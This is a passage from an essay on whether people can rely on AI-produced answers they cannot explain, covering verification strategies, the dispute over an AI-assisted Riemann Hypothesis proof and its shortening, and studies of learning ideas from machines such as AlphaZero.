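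Another option is to use a simpler answer that people can check. Suppose an oracle gives a city two plans for its water supply. One would save £12 million, but nobody can understand it. The other would save £10 million, and the city's engineers have checked it. If a failure would cost £1 billion, the opaque plan needs a 98.8 per cent chance of success to be better than doing nothing. It needs a 99.8 per cent chance to be better than the checked plan, because the city would be risking £1 billion for an extra £2 million. People who compare an opaque answer only with doing nothing will accept too much risk.

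Park would require AI systems to put the claims that an important decision depends on into a form that a machine can check. This could catch a faulty calculation in the water plan even if people could not follow the plan as a whole. As Park acknowledges, the check would not catch a false premise or a badly worded question.

People can also ask someone else to derive the answer without seeing the first attempt. For a drug, this could mean a second trial at another hospital. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography, which makes it less likely that the warning rests entirely on one company's mistake, though they don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. A second derivation may take as much work as the first, and it adds little if both derivations rely on the same false assumption.

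Waiting can be worthwhile even when an answer already passes the decision rule. Suppose an answer has a 99.95 per cent chance of being right, and acting on a wrong answer would lose a thousand times what acting on a right one would gain. Acting now is worth about half of the gain on average. If a month of testing would catch nine in ten wrong answers but lose a tenth of the gain, waiting is worth about 85 per cent of it. But if the tests are unlikely to reveal anything, waiting delays the gain and barely reduces the risk.

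If the possible loss is enormous and no test or small trial would reveal much, people can refuse to act. They then give up whatever benefit the answer would have brought, which for a cure could be many lives saved. If the answer itself is dangerous, refusing to use it may not be enough, because somebody else could steal it. People would then have to not ask the question at all, as the US government reportedly wanted the AI companies to do with cryptography.

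### How much explanation people should demand

The case for relying on opaque answers starts from the fact that being able to explain a treatment doesn't make it work. For centuries doctors had a detailed theory of why bleeding helped patients, and they harmed many people by acting on it. They would have done better to trust a careful trial. Zittrain cites a machine-learning system that predicts one-year survival for patients with a particular lung disease better than the best physicians do. A hospital that instead used a physician's less accurate forecast because she could explain it would be choosing worse care.

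An explanation may also never come. The philosopher David Weinberger suggests that a computer can predict some patterns in nature that nobody can reduce to a simple theory. If so, people who insist on a theory will give up those predictions without gaining any understanding. When a prediction could have led to a cure, the decision to wait also harms the patients who go without it, though people rarely count them among its victims.

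The case against acting on an unchecked answer is strongest when the problem is new and the stakes are high. A new drug has a record from trials and doctors can withdraw it, but an oracle's plan to change the climate might have no comparable record and might be impossible to reverse. Past success can also be a coincidence. Zittrain mentions an almost perfect correlation between the divorce rate in Maine and how much margarine Americans ate. A system that searches enough data will find many such patterns, and people who don't know why a pattern holds can't tell when it is about to end. A theory would give them some warning, because they could check whether its assumptions still apply.

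Competition can take away people's freedom to choose how much to check, on which both arguments depend. Suppose checking adds 10 per cent to a firm's costs, while each firm that doesn't check has a 1 per cent chance of disaster every year. After ten years, about 90 per cent of the firms that don't check will have had no disaster, and their lower prices may have driven the firms that check out of business. If most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, even a firm that knows the odds may stop checking. Mattsson and colleagues describe similar pressure on AI developers, who could make answers less useful to attackers by making them less precise but would lose customers.

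Drug regulation reduces this pressure by requiring every company to run trials, so a company that would run them anyway doesn't lose out to one that would skip them. AI companies may already face something similar. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the government has rejected or pulled back several. But these reviews are secret, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet.

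## Working out the explanation after the answer

People who accept an answer without an explanation can still look for one afterwards. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a small example of such an explanation. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he knows without a calculator that this is wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. A calculator would also show that the answer is wrong, but not that every even answer to such a multiplication is wrong. Buzzard says that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could work out the result again from the idea.

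Mathematicians sometimes don't fully understand their own proofs. Peter Scholze, a number theorist, finished a proof so intricate that he doubted he could rebuild it in his head (Quanta Magazine, 2021), and he wasn't certain it was right. He asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard whether Lean, a program that checks proofs, could verify it. Volunteers confirmed the central part in 2021, and Scholze wrote afterwards that working with them had taught him what made the argument work.

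### What a correct proof can leave out

William Thurston, a Fields medalist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that theorems and proofs are a means to that end. He thought the quarrel over the four-colour theorem arose because people who believed the theorem still wanted to know why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

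Thurston had seen what happens when proofs come faster than people can understand them. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years most other mathematicians had left the subject, and some were warning students away because they thought Thurston would soon solve everything. He believed plenty of good questions remained, but his papers relied on ways of thinking he had not taught anyone, so few people could join in. In his next subject he spent much more time explaining his ideas, and other people used them to prove many theorems.

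Terence Tao makes a similar complaint about AI. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" and comparing the process to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the land barren. The column presents this as a comment on the Riemann proof, but Tao had already made the general point before that proof existed. In an October lecture quoted in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, he called further blind pursuit of problem-solving alone "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He does not want mathematicians to give up AI, and his summary of the lecture, Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, describes a future in which they use it to sustain their community and understanding.

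Most of what Tao fears losing is a by-product of working on proofs. People who spend a year on a proof become experts, learn which approaches fail and notice new questions, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* explains. Tao calls the insight that surrounds a proof its "penumbra", according to Superinteressante, and divides mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the other three alone.

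### The quarrel over the Riemann proof

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, whose rival proof came out the same day, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* He had also spent months examining Masullo's manuscript. But people with no connection to Masullo had similar complaints. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal said that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing the result, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Maksym Radziwiłł said that the purpose of mathematics is to answer the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all.

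According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said he had released only code because a full written version would be unreadable, and that he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. He also expected the argument to get much shorter. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he predicted that people would simplify it massively, "likely immediately". A few days later he argued that the hypothesis "should be easy" and that most of his proof would turn out to be unnecessary.

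Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, tells his students that the goal is understanding, not being the first to press a button, but he defended Alpöge. Borrowing an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he imagined a library that holds every possible book. Alpöge had found the book with the proof in it and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari concluded, according to Hindustan Times.

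Calegari seems right that publishing the code didn't hurt anyone's chance of understanding the proof. If Alpöge had withheld the code until he understood the proof, everyone else would have had to wait for him. But the critics are right that he left a lot of tidying to other people. More than a hundred volunteers started cleaning up the code, and then his colleagues at Anthropic published a far shorter version five days after the original. Waiting less than a week would have saved the volunteers most of that work, although Alpöge may not have known how quickly his colleagues could produce the shorter version.

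### How far the proofs have shrunk

Luke Sernau, the Anthropic researcher who led the work to shorten the proof, published two new versions on November 25, 2026. Both prove the same results as the original, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and outside mathematicians ran several checkers on the compact version without finding an error. The reading times below assume, as before, that someone reads full-time and spends ten seconds on each line.

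| Version | Lines of code | Time for one person to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 17.4 million | About 24 years |
| Readable version | About 300,000 | About 5 months |
| Compact version | About 76,000 | About 5 weeks |

The compact version is less than 0.5 per cent of the size of the original. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that it compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary machine, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful one.

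Deleting unused code would not have achieved this. Volunteers who tried it could remove only about 8 per cent, and their trimmed version never compiled. Nearly everything in the original led to the theorem, though often by a roundabout route. Suppose one file contains a long proof that a number is below 100, and another file uses this only to conclude that the number is below 1,000, which can be proved in two lines. A program that looks for unused code will keep the long proof because something depends on it. Sernau says he expanded the definitions until the proof was one long, flat argument, looked for steps to simplify across the old boundaries between files, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

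An outsider called jychang said he had finished about 70 per cent of a proof in 35,000 lines, using one agent on a $100 ChatGPT plan.

Radziwiłł's half-page version of OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof is about a hundredth of the original length. He could write it because he understood the argument, but it is enough only for readers who know the theorems behind it. People have also built on machine proofs. After OpenAI's model refuted Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart, human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). That would have been very hard if they couldn't understand the ideas.

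The Riemann case is different because Claude wrote all of the shorter code and its documentation, while Sernau and his colleagues gave directions. No mathematician had read the code through when it was released. One person could now read the proof in a few weeks, but a short proof may still depend on ideas that people have not learned.

The proof's length made only the first version essentially opaque in Humphreys' sense. A far shorter proof of the same theorem was available five days later. A shorter proof could still use ideas that people can't understand, but the early signs are fairly good. Michael Rubinstein's first guide to the proof, written with help from AI, ran to 265 pages and left 13 assumptions unproved. He has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly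 divisible but can't be very large. A simple example shows why this is useful: a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −999 and 999 must be 0.

Other people have used AI to produce two accounts of the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages and one of 1,155. Nobody has independently reviewed either in full. On November 29 the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions, though its proof takes three outside results as axioms. The extension would be good evidence that somebody understood the method if a person had made it, but an AI system can extend a proof without anyone understanding it.

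The proofs of some theorems cannot be shortened in this way. Suppose there were a formula that took the length of any provable statement and gave a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether a statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement, so there is no such formula, and some short statements have only enormously long proofs. This argument doesn't show whether any theorem that people care about is among them. The four-colour theorem may be, since nobody has found a proof that people can check without a computer.

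### Learning from a machine's ideas

Chess offers a test of whether people can learn ideas that a machine developed without them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked inside it for ideas that strong players did not already have:

1. They took positions in which AlphaZero had compared several continuations, and recorded its internal numbers along the best line and along worse ones.
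2. They searched for a simple weighted sum of those numbers that was consistently higher along the best line. Each such sum was a candidate concept.
3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where the concept was prominent. If it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of that kind, they counted the concept as teachable.
4. They kept concepts that were easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from the patterns in human games.

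Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. The researchers did not put the concepts into words. All four did better on the new puzzles, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

Those gains are not very precise, because each player had only about a dozen puzzles at each stage and 6 points is a single extra puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. In the third step, the researchers discarded any concept they couldn't teach even to another version of AlphaZero. The study is good evidence that experts can learn some of a machine's ideas, but little evidence about whether they can learn the hardest ones.

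Mario Krenn's group went further and explained the general idea behind a computer's design. One of the group's programs designed an experiment that entangled photons in a way the physicists did not recognise. They studied the design and saw that it made the paths of photons from different crystals overlap, so that nobody could tell which crystal had produced them. Physicists had used a version of this technique in 1991, but not to entangle photons. Krenn's group named the idea "entanglement by path identity" in 2017 and used it to design other experiments.

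They then found a way to draw it, with each detector as a dot and each crystal that can emit a pair of photons as a line between two dots. All the detectors fire together only if the crystals that emit pairs connect each dot to exactly one other. Four dots can be paired off in exactly three ways, so a physicist can see without any calculation that the basic method combines at most three such alternatives for four photons. This is very close to Buzzard's test, since someone who knows the idea can work out what the machine would find and what it could never find.

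Krenn had an advantage over anyone reading the Riemann proof, because a design for an experiment fits on one page and the physics behind it was mostly familiar.

### Is it enough that the answer works?

Many people don't need an explanation. The diabetes drug metformin has helped patients for decades without being fully explained, as aspirin did for most of its history. Anyone who thinks control is enough can say that finding an explanation would only satisfy curiosity. Chess seems to support this view. Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* that top players are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with engines whose moves they often can't explain. Restricting the engines to moves that people understand would make them weaker.

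Matthew Carter, a computational biologist, nevertheless thinks that AI may soon make discoveries in concepts that don't correspond to ours, and that these could be useless to us. He argues that people can't deploy what they can't interpret, and a discovery has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before it helps anyone. His own example of metformin suggests that people can deploy a drug with less understanding than this, because a regulator has to know what the drug is, how much to give and what happened in the trials, but not why it works. Carter accepts that legibility is a matter of degree, and notes that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. His argument is strongest where people can't tell what a finding is about or which of a million findings to try first.

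He wants institutions to build public stores of AI findings and separate AI systems to explain them. In mathematics, a proof checker could test what such a system wrote. In biology, people would again face the problem of the reporter and the diamond, since they would have a clear explanation but no easy way to know whether it was the real one.

Carter also describes the philosopher Brandon Boesch's view that people will always be curious, so they will pursue their own science alongside the machines' science. Chess players, for example, kept playing after computers overtook them. But someone who thinks control is enough can agree that people will stay curious and still doubt that governments should pay for human science. A better reply is that control depends on knowing what to ask for. Krenn's group could ask for new kinds of experiment only after it had understood the old one.

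People may also stop looking because they think they already understand. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, warned of three such illusions in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). Scientists may believe they understand something more deeply than they do because their tools predict it well. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. And they may think an AI system has no point of view, although it reflects the data and choices of the people who built it. Messeri and Crockett fear that science will produce more while people understand less, especially if most laboratories rely on the same few tools.

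Asking people to explain something can expose the first illusion. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated how well they understood everyday things such as zips, then tried to write down how those things work, and usually lowered their ratings. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a rule for 2027 that every submission must include a video in which an author explains the work, because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rule could have a similar effect, but an author can still read out a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody watching a recording can interrupt to ask why a step is necessary.

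Researchers also need a reason to explain. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), the mathematics broadcaster Grant Sanderson proposes that universities give "motivated explanations" credit comparable to what they have given new proofs. A proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, whereas a motivated explanation may introduce the definition only after the reader has met the problem it solves, and may start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. Sanderson admits that no program will ever check such explanations as Lean checks proofs, so people will have to judge them. At present the work can be hard to justify. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which introduces whole fields in this way, and he said that winning a Fields Medal had left him freer to take it on.
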